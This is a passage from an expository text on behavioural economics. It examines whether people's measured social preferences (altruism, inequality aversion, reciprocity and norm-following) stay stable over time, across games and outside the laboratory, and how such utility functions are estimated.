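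Retests over longer periods give similar figures. Fehr and Charness describe a study in which Fehr, Epper and Senn gave 415 Swiss adults the same choices in 2017 and 2020. About 55 per cent of the choices were identical, and 67 per cent were identical or one step away. The correlations between the 2017 and 2020 estimates of the two parameters were 0.46 and 0.43, and 68 per cent of people kept their type. Of those who cared about others in 2017, whether as altruists or because they disliked inequality, 89 per cent still did in 2020. Forty per cent of those who had been selfish now cared about others.

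The correlations after three years are only a little lower than those after three months. If preferences drifted steadily, we would expect a much bigger drop over a period twelve times as long. The two studies tested different people with different choices, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the instability in both is noise.

In the German Internet Panel, 2,583 people took a shorter test in 2016 and 2018, and 60 per cent fell into the same one of four types both times. In 2016 the test classified 76 per cent as altruistic or inequality averse, and 84.5 per cent of these were in one of those two types again in 2018. That figure is high partly because most people were in these types anyway. If the overall share stayed at 76 per cent, about half of the people classified as selfish or envious in 2016 must have moved into them by 2018.

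The lowest correlations, 0.21 to 0.32, come from Chuang and Schechter, who compared survey measures of negative reciprocity taken in 2007, 2009 and 2010. Survey answers are probably noisier than a long series of paid choices, so these low correlations don't show that the wish to punish is less stable than altruism.

The results are more mixed when researchers retest a strategy instead of a parameter. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that repeated the same dilemma with the same payoffs. It focuses mainly on *conditional cooperation*, which means cooperating if and only if the other player does. In one public-goods experiment, half of the participants chose the same strategy all three times over five months. In another, only 37 per cent did so in all five repetitions, although people who had cooperated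 conditionally before were likely to do so again. Two experiments with sequential prisoner's dilemmas found that conditional cooperation declined with repetition. If most people become less cooperative at a similar rate, their ranking could stay the same while their behaviour changes a good deal.

### The same people in different games

A retest with identical choices can't show whether an estimate from one game applies to another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested this for Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion. They had 72 students play four games without learning any results until the end, and analysed the 61 whose answers gave clear estimates.

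Two of the games supplied the parameters. In an ultimatum game over £20, a responder who accepts £6 but rejects £5 is indifferent at around £5.50. Accepting £5.50 would leave her £9 behind, so *α*, the amount she minds each pound of being behind, is 5.5/9 = 0.61. In a modified dictator game, students chose either to keep £20 and leave the other player nothing, or to have both players receive an equal payment, which ranged from nothing to £20 each. A student who switches to the equal payment at £12 each is indifferent at around £11.50, so 20 − 20*β* = 11.5 and *β*, the amount she minds each pound of being ahead, is about 0.43.

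Blanco and colleagues then used these parameters to predict four other decisions. Some of the predictions assume that players know how inequality averse the others are.

| Decision | Who should do it, according to the model | Number who should | Number who did | Did it, among those who should | Did it, among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | *β* above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
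| Contribute nothing to the public good | *β* below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover in the prisoner's dilemma | *α* below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Cooperate as second mover after cooperation | *β* above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

In the first three rows, the model predicts roughly how many people will act a certain way but is largely wrong about which people will. Students predicted to cooperate as first movers were no more likely to do so than students predicted not to. An experimenter who had measured inequality aversion in one group and tested the predictions on another would have thought the model did quite well.

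The last row shows the opposite pattern. Fewer students cooperated than predicted, but those with a high *β* were more than twice as likely to cooperate as those with a low one. Students' ranking by *β* carried over from the dictator game better than the size of their *β* did. Reciprocity can't explain the shortfall, because cooperating is a kind act by the first mover and should make second movers more generous than their *β* implies. Perhaps the dictator game produced high estimates of *β* because its selfish option left the other player with nothing, whereas a betrayed first mover still got £7.

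The second mover's decision is also the only one of the four that never depends on beliefs, since she already knows what the first mover did. Beliefs could explain some of the failures elsewhere, even if preferences were the same in every game. A student with a high *β* may contribute nothing to the public good because she expects the other player to contribute nothing, and a first mover's choice depends on whether she expects the second mover to cooperate in return. But beliefs can't explain why only 18 of the 33 students with a *β* above 0.5 offered half in the ultimatum game, or why 13 of the 20 with a *β* below 0.3 contributed to the public good, because the model's predictions for these students don't depend on what they expect. Noise may explain part of this, because each parameter came from a single switching point and students made most of the decisions only once.

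Blanco and colleagues propose instead that the model captures different motives in different games, and that someone with one strong motive needn't have much of another. In their data, *α* and *β* were uncorrelated. A student who rejects a low offer may be angry at the proposer rather than averse to being behind, in which case her *α* will be a poor predictor of how she behaves when nobody has treated her badly. Blount's ultimatum experiment showed that choices can look inconsistent under one theory and be consistent under another.

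The students' decisions were related across games, though not in the way the model predicts. Students who cooperated as second mover also tended to cooperate as first mover (a correlation of 0.43), contribute to the public good (0.41) and make larger ultimatum offers (0.49). Nine students were cooperative in all four decisions and eleven in none. That makes 20 students in these two groups, compared with the eight or so we would expect if the decisions were unrelated. Beliefs may explain part of this, because people who cooperate tend to expect others to do the same.

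In *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schneider and Shields (2022) also had the same people play dictator games and prisoner's dilemmas, but they concluded that social preferences were consistent across the two. Behaviour still depended on a player's position. When mutual cooperation paid one player $6 and the other $4, players who stood to get $6 acted as if they wanted to maximise the total, while those who stood to get $4 acted as if they disliked inequality. A single utility function could produce both patterns if it put more weight on the other player's payoff when one is ahead, so preferences need not change with the role.

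Bruhin and colleagues had much more data on each person, and their predictions were better. At the second session, their students also played ten trust games. If the first player trusted the student, the student could keep 1,200 points and leave the first player with nothing, or give up some points so that the first player got 900. The amount the student had to give up ranged from 0 to 900 points across the games. Age, gender, personality and similar variables explained 5.9 per cent of the variation in who repaid the trust. Adding the prediction from each student's type raised this to 34.9 per cent, and adding the student's individual estimates raised it only to 37.4 per cent. In two games where students could pay to reward or punish another player, the figures were 3.5, 26.7 and 30.2 per cent.

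This is good evidence that preferences measured in one set of choices help predict behaviour in another, at least on the same day. It also suggests that much of the variation between individuals of the same type was noise, since accounting for it barely improved the predictions.

The model's errors mostly concerned reciprocity. It predicted that a moderate altruist who would pay 15 cents to give someone a dollar would give up at most about 135 points to give the first player 900, but moderate altruists often gave up more to repay the first player. It also predicted that students who disliked being behind would never repay, but they did so about as often as the moderate altruists. Both kinds of altruist punished a player who took 900 points and left them with 300 when she could have chosen 600 each, although their estimated parameters implied they would never punish anyone.

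Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and unkindness were more obvious in these games than in the 117 choices. If so, people's taste for reciprocity could be stable while their perception of an act's kindness varies from game to game. That is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to measure perceived kindness separately from the choices, as Krupka and Weber do with appropriateness.

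### Eight versions of one dilemma

Baader and colleagues used one game and changed only its payoffs. In two online experiments, 106 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 143 students in Nottingham played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas. As second movers, they decided in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. They received no feedback between games.

More than 70 per cent of people changed their plan at least once across the eight games. Among the workers, 13 per cent cooperated conditionally in every game and another 13 per cent always defected, compared with 10 and 19 per cent of the students. Calling someone a "conditional cooperator" on the basis of one game is risky, because the same person may well defect in the next.

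A fixed preference could produce these changes. Suppose that both players get *R* if they cooperate, and that a second mover who defects against a cooperator gets *T* and leaves her with *S*. If he puts a weight of *w* on her payoff and 1 − *w* on his own, cooperating is worth *R* and defecting is worth *T* − *w*(*T* − *S*). He cooperates if

*w* > (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*).

The table gives this threshold for each game, with *R* at 500 points throughout.

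| *T* | *S* | Weight needed to cooperate | Conditional cooperation, workers | Conditional cooperation, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20 | 0.17 | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| 600 | 40 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 600 | 90 | 0.20 | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| 600 | 180 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 800 | 20 | 0.38 | 38.7% | 32.9% |
| 800 | 40 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| 800 | 90 | 0.42 | 33.0% | 28.0% |
| 800 | 180 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

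Someone with a weight of 0.3 would cooperate in the first four games and defect in the last four, so his behaviour would look unstable although his utility function never changed. Cooperation was less common in the games with higher thresholds, but the pattern was irregular, and some people cooperated more when defecting became more profitable. So fixed preferences can explain the data only if people also make errors.

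However, selfishness might also explain the data if we allow for errors. A selfish person who sometimes makes mistakes should make them more often when they cost 100 points than when they cost 300. He might even respond to how much the first mover stands to lose, because a first mover with more to lose is less likely to cooperate, so his own plan for responding to cooperation is less likely to matter.

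To separate these explanations, Baader and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which 97 second movers each played 64 games. Defection by the first mover ended the game, so second movers needed to respond only to cooperation. In 16 of the games, *T* was only 400, so second movers earned 100 points more by cooperating than by defecting, and they cooperated 97 per cent of the time. If selfish people choose the less profitable option about 3 per cent of the time when it earns them 100 points less, they should also cooperate only about 3 per cent of the time when *T* is 600. Second movers cooperated far more often than that, and even when *T* was 1,000 they cooperated 20 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't perfect, because people may have expected more first movers to cooperate when *T* was low, which would have made them choose more carefully.

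Baader and colleagues dealt with this by asking for beliefs as well. If a second mover thinks that the first mover will cooperate with probability *q*, the expected advantage of defecting is

*q*[(*T* − *R*) − *w*(*T* − *S*)].

In their model, he cooperates if this is smaller than a random number, drawn anew for each game from a normal distribution. The distribution's mean represents a general tendency to cooperate or defect, and its standard deviation represents noise. They estimated these two numbers and *w* separately for each person.

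For 26 of the 97 people this was impossible, because their choices followed a rule so exactly that there was no noise to estimate. They included twelve who always maximised their own payoff and six who always cooperated. Of the 70 others whose estimates were usable, 64 had a weight significantly above zero, and the average weight was 0.41. The model matched 89 per cent of these people's choices, compared with 80 per cent for a version in which everybody was selfish but made errors. It still did better after a correction for its extra parameter.

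One utility function per person, plus noise, accounts for most of the switching. But Baader and colleagues used all 64 games both to estimate the weights and to check the fit. Estimating the weights from half of the games and predicting choices in the other half would have been a stricter test. People also played all the games within a single hour, and the games differed only in their payoffs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the weights would stay the same with different wording or a different audience.

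They also tested whether second movers were more generous when the first mover had given up more by cooperating, as a theory of reciprocity might predict. The weight varied significantly with this amount for only four of 68 people, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance at the significance level used. But every choice in the experiment was a response to cooperation, so the test would have missed any gratitude that stayed the same however much the first mover had given up. That gratitude would have raised the estimate of *w* instead. Estimates from dictator games, where there is nobody to be grateful to, average 0.47 and 0.48, so gratitude probably didn't add much.

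### From the laboratory to the field

Someone's preferences may be the same in every laboratory game and still not describe how that person behaves at work. Levitt and List, whose utility function includes a moral term, argue that laboratories differ from most other places in ways that matter in that function. Experimenters watch closely, the stakes are small, the situation is unfamiliar, and the participants have chosen to take part. If people feel worse about acting selfishly when they are watched, experiments will exaggerate how generous they are elsewhere.

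Their best example is List's study of sports-card dealers. In a laboratory-style experiment, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more money, which looks like reciprocity. When dealers traded in their usual market and didn't know they were being studied, a generous offer had much less effect on quality, especially among dealers with no local reputation to protect.

Camerer replied that List's data don't establish this gap securely. He also argued that experiments are meant to show how incentives, information and rules affect behaviour in general, so they needn't resemble any particular place outside the laboratory. When researchers match the features of the two settings closely, he said, laboratory results usually carry over. This is a reasonable defence of experiments, but it makes the prediction depend on how closely the settings match. A gap between laboratory and market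 is also consistent with a stable utility function if that function includes an image term.

The choice of participants can bias the results in the other direction, because most experiments use students, who tend to be less generous than other people. Fehr and Charness cite a study in which a representative sample of Americans gave away 39 per cent of their money in dictator games, whereas Caltech students gave 14 per cent. In Norway, a representative sample gave about 41 per cent, while male students gave 23 per cent and female students 32 per cent. Applying the students' parameters to the whole population would underestimate its generosity, whatever the effect of scrutiny.

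None of this shows whether people who are generous in the laboratory are also generous outside it. Bruhin and colleagues list studies that found such a link for trust, charitable giving and contributions to public goods. In one, Karlan had borrowers in Peru play a trust game, and those who returned more money were more likely to repay their loans over the following year.

Burks and colleagues came closer to testing reciprocity itself. They had trainee truck drivers play a sequential prisoner's dilemma and then followed them on the job, where drivers could take the trouble to send two kinds of message. One reported that a trailer needed repair, which would help whichever driver picked it up next, and the other helped only the researchers. Drivers who had cooperated as second movers were more likely to send the first kind, but not the second. If the drivers cared more about fellow drivers than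 about researchers, a stable utility function would need a different weight for each group, and a game with an anonymous partner would measure only one of those weights.

In a more systematic comparison, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez had the same people play several standard games, observed how they responded to requests for help and donations in everyday situations, and asked about their past behaviour. The games did not predict either the observed responses or the reported past behaviour well.

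Noise makes that result hard to interpret. If two measures reflect exactly the same trait, the correlation between them is the square root of the product of their test-retest correlations. If a game has a test-retest correlation of 0.5 and a single request for help has one of 0.3, the correlation between them would be at most √0.15, or 0.39, even if one unchanging preference lay behind both. A weak correlation between one game and one request is therefore poor evidence that preferences change outside the laboratory. Whatever the reason for the weak correlation, the game is still a poor predictor of who will help. Repeated measurements outside the laboratory are more encouraging. Fehr and Charness report that people's contributions of money and labour to a real public good were positively correlated over six years.

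Another problem, raised by the philosopher James Woodward, is that most cooperation outside the laboratory takes place between people who will meet again. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player and a guilt-prone one may both cooperate for years, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which is which. One-shot games are useful because they remove the selfish reason to cooperate. But to apply the results to repeated dealings, we have to assume that the social preference stays as strong when the selfish reason returns.

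There are reasons to doubt this. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, sending money is less kind when the sender expects to profit from it. A colleague who helps because she expects help next week is less kind than a stranger who helps once, so a person with a fixed taste for reciprocity would have less kindness to return. Repetition could also strengthen a social preference, if people come to care about partners they know. To test for stability, an experimenter could estimate each person's utility function in one-shot games, have the same people play repeated games with a known chance of another round, and ask what they expect their partners to do. Stable functions should predict who still cooperates in a round that everyone knows is the last.

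## Estimating utility functions that contain a norm term

Experimenters can estimate how much people care about others' payoffs by varying those payoffs. A norm has no payoff of its own to vary, so an analyst has to change how much people give up by following it, or who can see whether they follow it, and infer how much the norm matters from how much their behaviour changes.

### Recovering the trustee's preferences

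Take again the trustee who can keep $30, or return $12 and keep $18. The norm makes returning the money worth an extra $5 to him, and being watched makes it worth another $10. An analyst who doesn't know these two figures starts by writing down a function that leaves them blank. The trustee's net gain from returning the money is

*D* = *n* + *ms* − *c*,

where *n* is the norm term, *m* is the image term, *c* is the cost of returning the money, and *s* is 1 if someone is watching and 0 if not.

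Taken literally, this function implies that all trustees with the same preferences do the same thing, so one exception would refute it. Analysts therefore add a random error to the value of each option. Under the most common assumption about these errors, called *logit choice*, the trustee returns the money with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*kD*)),

where exp(*z*) is 2.718 raised to the power *z*. The sensitivity *k* measures how closely choices follow utility. If *k* is 0, the trustee might as well toss a coin, and if *k* is very large, he almost always picks the better option. With *k* = 0.5, a watched trustee gains 3 by returning the money and does so with probability 0.82. An unwatched one loses 7 and does so with probability 0.03.

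The analyst then looks for the values of *n*, *m* and *k* that make the observed choices most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. Suppose eight out of ten trustees return the money. If each returned it with probability 0.5, the chance of exactly these ten choices would be about 1 in 1,000. With a probability of 0.82, it would be about 1 in 150, so values of *n*, *m* and *k* that imply 0.82 fit much better.

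But many different combinations of values imply 0.82. Even if the analyst knows that *k* is 0.5, she can infer from watched choices only that the norm and image terms add up to 15. If she attributes all 15 to the norm, she will predict that 82 per cent of trustees return the money in private, when only 3 per cent do. To separate the norm term of 5 from the image term of 10, she also needs data on choices that trustees make in private.

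If she doesn't know *k*, she also has to vary the cost. The table compares the true values with a false set that fits equally well as long as returning the money always costs $12.

| Condition | Share returning if *n* = 5, *m* = 10, *k* = 0.5 | Share returning if *n* = 8.5, *m* = 5, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Watched, cost $12 | 82% | 82% |
| Unwatched, cost $12 | 3% | 3% |
| Watched, cost $8 | 97% | 99.6% |
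| Unwatched, cost $8 | 18% | 62% |

The false values make the norm term nearly twice as large as the image term, when it should be half as large. Trustees facing a cost of $12 would not reveal the error, however many were observed, but a few dozen unwatched trustees facing a cost of $8 probably would.

Estimates are imprecise when nearly everyone in a condition does the same thing. If six rather than three of 100 unwatched trustees returned the $12, the estimate of *n* would rise from about 5 to about 6.5. The norm term may also include motives that the analyst left out. A trustee who simply likes the sender to have more money will appear to follow a norm, unless the experimenter varies how much the sender receives for each dollar the trustee gives up.

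If trustees return the money in 82 per cent of choices, it could be that every trustee returns it 82 per cent of the time, or that 82 trustees in 100 always return it and the rest never do. To distinguish these cases, the analyst needs several choices from each person. With many choices per person, she can estimate separate parameter values for each one. With fewer, she can sort people into a handful of types, as Bruhin and colleagues did.

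The last step is to predict choices that were not used to fit the function. The true values imply that 8 per cent of unwatched trustees will return the money when it costs them $10. If 40 per cent do, something is wrong with the function, even if it fitted the choices at $8 and $12 well.

### Measuring the norm separately

The number *n* is chosen to fit the trustee's choices, so it can't explain why he behaves differently when the situation changes. The alternative is to measure how appropriate each action is and estimate only how much people care about appropriateness. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber had 199 people rate the options in a dictator game and paid them for matching the most common rating. Some read about a dictator who starts with $10 and can give any of it away. Others read about a "bully" version in which both players start with $5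 and the dictator can give or take up to $5.

Both versions allow the same final splits, but the ratings differed. On a scale from −1 to 1, leaving the recipient with $2 scored −0.44 if the dictator gave him the $2 and −0.67 if she took $3 of his $5. Equal splits scored 0.87 and 0.93, respectively. Anything between an equal split and keeping everything therefore looks worse in the bully version. Krupka and Weber predicted that more dictators would split equally in that version, and that more of the rest would keep everything.

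They then had 106 other people play for money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17 per cent split equally in the ordinary version and 37 per cent in the bully version. Among those who left the recipient with less than half, the share who left him nothing rose from 40 to 52 per cent. The second difference is significant in Krupka and Weber's regression, but the two groups had 40 and 31 people, so it could easily be due to chance. Other experimenters have failed to reproduce the effect of this framing on giving.

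Krupka and Weber fitted a logit model in which each dollar adds 0.656 to the value of an option and each point of appropriateness adds 1.858. A point is therefore worth $2.83, and people would pay $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate, a difference of two points. For every 100 dictators who keep everything, the model predicts 84 who split equally in the ordinary version of the dictator game and 113 in the bully version. The actual figures were 50 and 113. The model correctly predicts that equal splits are less common than keeping everything in the ordinary version and more common in the bully version, but it overstates how many people share equally in the ordinary one.

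The raters also judged options from older experiments. In the game where dictators could leave with $10, choices implied that people would pay $5.68 to comply with the norm. In List's experiment, where dictators had $5 to share and could sometimes take a dollar, the figure was $2.67. The gap is large given the standard errors of 49 cents for the bully experiment and 98 cents for List's. But as a share of the money at stake, $5.66 out of $10 and $2.67 out of $5 are almost the same. A norm term that grows with the stakes would fit both experiments better than one fixed in dollars.

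This may be why weights from the bully experiment predicted too much sharing when Krupka and Weber applied them to List's game. The weights did predict the main effect of adding the option to take money. Raters scored sharing nothing at −0.75 in the ordinary version of List's game but only −0.26 when the dictator could have taken a dollar, so sharing nothing becomes more attractive even though people care about norms as much as before.

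Ratings don't separate the norm term from the image term. Leaving the game with $10, in which case the recipient never hears of it, scored −0.07, while staying and keeping $10 scored −0.82. The money is the same, so the raters were presumably responding to what the recipient would know. A function with only a norm term can then predict that people leave, but it counts part of the effect of secrecy as a change in the norm. Capraro and Perc object that people in anonymous games follow their own view of what is right. This raises a similar problem, because raters earn money for guessing what others will say.

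There is reasonable evidence that the ratings measure norms. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, obtained similar ratings from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, so raters don't seem to skew their ratings in their own favour. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, tried the method on tipping and punctuality, where norms are known to differ between countries. In an earlier account of that work, foreign-born students' ratings differed in the expected direction depending on whether they had to match American students or people from their home country. Raters also don't just report what people usually do, since almost all of them called an equal split very appropriate, yet most dictators didn't choose it.

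### Measuring how much each person cares about rules

Krupka and Weber's estimate is an average over everyone. To measure how much each person cares about norms, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, had people steer an on-screen stick figure past five red traffic lights. Each player started with €8 and lost 8 cents for every second the task took. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green, which took five seconds at each light, but players could walk on at any time. Obeying the rule at every light cost €2 and helped nobody, so neither selfishness nor concern for other people's payoffs gives any reason to wait.

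Even so, 62.5 per cent waited at every light. When the instructions left out the sentence about the rule, only 12.5 per cent waited that long. If waiting time measures a general concern for norms, it should predict behaviour in other games that have a norm.

In a repeated public-goods game, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov secretly put the people who had waited longest (the rule-followers) in groups together and the rest (the rule-breakers) in others. Both kinds of group began by contributing 58 per cent of their money, but by the tenth round the rule-followers were contributing 64 per cent and the rule-breakers 29 per cent. In mixed groups, waiting time didn't predict who contributed more, which counts against the idea that rule-followers are simply more generous.

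Kimbrough and Vostroknutov explain both results with a norm of matching what others give. In the mixed groups, a person who hadn't waited ignored what the others had contributed in the previous round, while someone who had waited 25 seconds gave about 20 cents more for each extra euro the others had given on average. A reciprocity norm would produce this difference between rule-followers and rule-breakers, but the evidence for the difference is weak (*p* = 0.078).

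The evidence from trust games is no stronger. Trustees in rule-following groups returned about 36 cents more for each euro sent at the start of the experiment (*p* = 0.068). Senders in those groups roughly broke even, while those in the other groups lost money. In the ultimatum game, the correlation between waiting time and the smallest offer a responder would accept was only 0.03. A clear difference appeared only at the extremes, where the seven most obedient responders demanded €5 out of €16 on average and the seven least obedient demanded €2.

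Kimbrough and Vostroknutov later collected appropriateness ratings for all four games and combined them with waiting times in a logit model. In the dictator and public-goods games, people who had waited longer put more weight on the norm, as expected. In the trust game, the estimated weight on the norm was negative for trustees. This is a problem for the method because the trust game was the only one of the four designed to study reciprocity. Part of the reason for the negative estimate is that raters thought it most appropriate to return everything, but almost no trustee returned more than half. Perhaps raters considered returning everything admirable, while trustees felt obliged only to share fairly.

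People may also wait at the lights because they want to please the experimenter, so it is unclear what waiting measures. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov reply that a wish to do what the experimenter expects is itself a concern for norms. That is reasonable inside the laboratory, but someone who obeys researchers may not feel equally bound to return a neighbour's favour. In a simpler task, where the rule was to put virtual balls in the less profitable of two buckets, obedience correlated at 0.41 with giving in the dictator game, compared with 0.19 for the traffic lights.

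### Comparing utility functions

A norm term can fit the data well and still be unnecessary if a simpler function fits equally well. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma*, compared six utility functions using the choices of 96 students in Zurich. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 5. Each student chose a move as first mover and a response to each possible move as second mover, and said how likely they thought others were to cooperate.

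One of the six functions has a norm term that economists call *Kantian morality*, because it rewards a person for acting as she would want everyone to act. She puts a weight of *κ* on what she would earn if the other player used the same strategy as she does, and 1 − *κ* on what she actually expects to earn. The students didn't know which role they would have. If both players repay cooperation, they earn 30 each. If both would cooperate when moving first but betray a cooperator when moving second, they earn 5 in the first role and 50 in the second, or 27.5 on average. The Kantian gain from repaying is therefore 2.5, while the selfish gain from betrayal is 20 points half the time, or 10 on average. She repays if 2.5*κ* is more than 10(1 − *κ*), which requires *κ* to be above 0.8.

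Miettinen and colleagues counted how many students' choices each utility function could explain when its parameters were allowed to differ between eight groups. To penalise permissive functions, they used a score that subtracts the share of possible beliefs under which the observed choices would have fitted anyway. They also fitted logit models and compared them by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises each extra parameter and is better when lower.

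| Function | Parameters | Students explained, eight groups | Penalised score, four groups | AIC, everyone alike | AIC, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 0 | 28% | 0.16 | 389 | 316 |
| Altruism | 1 | 44% | 0.02 | 391 | 309 |
| Inequality aversion | 2 | 60% | 0.28 | 350 | 234 |
| Charness and Rabin, payoffs only | 2 | 82% | 0.26 | 360 | 179 |
| Charness and Rabin, with reciprocity | 3 | 83% | 0.26 | 362 | 174 |
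| Kantian morality | 1 | 83% | 0.33 | 391 | 274 |

Which function fits best depends on the method. Kantian morality has the best penalised score, but when one set of parameters has to fit everyone, the best estimate of *κ* is zero. The function then makes the same predictions as selfishness, and its score includes a penalty of 2 for the unused parameter. Charness and Rabin's function does best when the students are divided into four groups. But Miettinen and colleagues formed those groups according to how the students responded as second movers, and then tested the functions on the same responses, so any function flexible enough to describe each group will do well.

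Adding reciprocity to Charness and Rabin's function explained the choices of just one more student, but this doesn't show that reciprocity is unimportant, because a single prisoner's dilemma can't distinguish it from some other motives. A second mover who repays cooperation and punishes defection may be reciprocating, or she may care about the other player only when she is ahead. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter would need to offer the same final payoffs with and without the first player's move, as Bruhin and colleagues did.

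Students' beliefs about others mattered a good deal in predicting who would cooperate first. Students who matched the other player's choice thought on average that 67 per cent of others would repay cooperation. Those who always defected thought that 35 per cent would, and the true figure was 47 per cent. If an analyst had assumed that everyone knew the true figure, a model of inequality aversion would have predicted that students who repay cooperation are less willing than selfish students to cooperate first. In fact, 92 per cent of the students who repaid cooperation also cooperated first, compared with 29 per cent of those who always defected.

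Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, collected far more data on each person. Their subjects played 18 games (prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games) and reported their beliefs in each. Dictator games would not have distinguished altruists from Kantians. If the experimenter triples every dollar given away, an altruist gives when she values the recipient's dollar at more than a third of her own, and a Kantian gives when *κ* is above a third, so their choices look identical. When the other player also moves, an altruist's choice depends more than a Kantian's on what she expects him to do.

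Van Leeuwen and Alger's function combines a Kantian term with Fehr and Schmidt's two inequality parameters, both of which can be negative. Adding the Kantian term improved the fit about as much as adding reciprocity, inequality aversion or altruism. More importantly, functions that combined the Kantian term with a concern for payoffs better predicted choices that had been left out of the fitting.

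The other parameters are less settled. In the 2021 version of the paper, the subjects fell into two types, one averse to inequality and the other spiteful, and both had a Kantian concern. A 2023 version by van Leeuwen and Alger describes two or three types who dislike being ahead, being behind, or both. In the article they published in 2024, all the types still have a Kantian concern, but the change in the other parameters suggests that those depend on the estimation method. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) used the same data to study ultimatum offers. In the utility functions they consider, only a spiteful responder ever rejects a positive offer, and a stronger moral concern makes her reject larger offers.

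Kantian morality is also a poor substitute for a norm of reciprocity. In the running example, the sender and trustee have $30 between them whether or not the trustee returns the $12. Someone equally likely to play either role would average $15 in both cases, so unless she dislikes risk, a Kantian concern gives her a reason to send the money but none to return it.

In *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chakraborty tested a simpler norm term, a fixed utility bonus for cooperating whatever the other player does. Pairs played five rounds, and in one version each round paid a quarter as much as the one before. Betraying a cooperator earned an extra 2 Canadian dollars in the first round but less than a cent in the last. Anyone whose bonus was large enough to make her cooperate in the first round should also have cooperated in the last, even with a partner who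 kept defecting.

Chakraborty estimates that only 1 to 4 per cent of players had a fixed bonus of this kind, while 6 to 20 per cent were altruists and 40 to 49 per cent were selfish. Another 36 to 45 per cent got a bonus only when both players cooperated. Within a single round, this conditional bonus affects a player's choice in the same way as López-Pérez's penalty for breaking a norm that the other player follows. If there is a norm of cooperation in this game, most people seem to follow it only when they expect their partner to do so.

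### Estimates from doorsteps and workplaces

Economists have also estimated functions of this sort outside the laboratory. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fundraisers door to door. Some households got a flyer beforehand with the time of the visit, so they could choose whether to be home. The flyer should make people who enjoy giving more likely to be home, and people who give only because it is hard to refuse less likely.

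The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 per cent. When it included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28 to 42 per cent, and most of the lost donations were under $10. To express the pressure in dollars, the economists needed to know how strongly money affects whether people open the door, just as the analyst in the trustee example needs to know *k*. They measured this in a companion experiment that offered households different amounts to answer a survey. They estimated that refusing a fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing $3.80 if the charity was local and $1.40 if it was from another state.

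These figures are closer to an image term than to a norm term, because in the model refusing lowers utility only when it happens face to face. The design doesn't measure the guilt that someone might feel about ignoring a charity even while hiding from it at home.

DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2022) studied reciprocity more directly in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*. They varied what workers earned for their effort, what that effort was worth to the employer, and whether the employer surprised them with a gift. The workers made an effort even without extra pay, but they didn't work harder when their effort was worth more to the employer. That fits a norm of doing a decent job, or satisfaction in doing one, better than it fits altruism towards the employer.

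The gift made people more willing to stay and do extra work, but it didn't make them work faster. Pay also strongly affected extra work but barely affected speed. If working faster is very hard, even a grateful worker won't speed up much. Without varying pay, the economists could have mistaken this difficulty for a lack of reciprocity.

### Whether fitted parameters predict anything new

Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked accused economists who study social preferences of fitting functions to data without then testing them properly. Their main target was Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion. They argued that Fehr and Schmidt chose parameters to fit experimental results that were already known, and had not shown that those parameters predicted new results. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had tested the model by taking one distribution of parameters from ultimatum games and applying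 it to quite different kinds of games.

Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, defended the field more broadly. Binmore and Shaked had complained of sweeping claims drawn from "very slender data". Eckel and Gintis answered that experimenters have found unselfish behaviour in ultimatum, trust, public-goods and other games in many countries. They added that scepticism is a reason to wait before accepting a theory, but not before proposing one. Fehr and Schmidt had proposed a theory, and others had tested it against its rivals.

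This is a good answer to the claim that people are selfish, but not to the objection about parameters. Thousands of rejected ultimatum offers show that responders care about something besides money, but not that a parameter estimated from those rejections will predict what the same people do elsewhere. When Blanco and colleagues tested this, inequality aversion predicted roughly how many people would behave in a certain way but largely failed to predict which ones.

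Other tests have gone better. Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie (2005), in *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, pointed out that a responder who can only accept or reject reveals very little about her utility function. They instead let 24 responders shrink the pie by any amount, which over 20 rounds gave enough detail to estimate a function for each person. These functions closely predicted how 24 other responders behaved in the ordinary ultimatum game. Breitmoser and Vorjohann's reference points also passed a test on new data, as did the Kantian term. But all these predictions concern games fairly similar to those used for fitting, played by students or similar subjects for modest sums.

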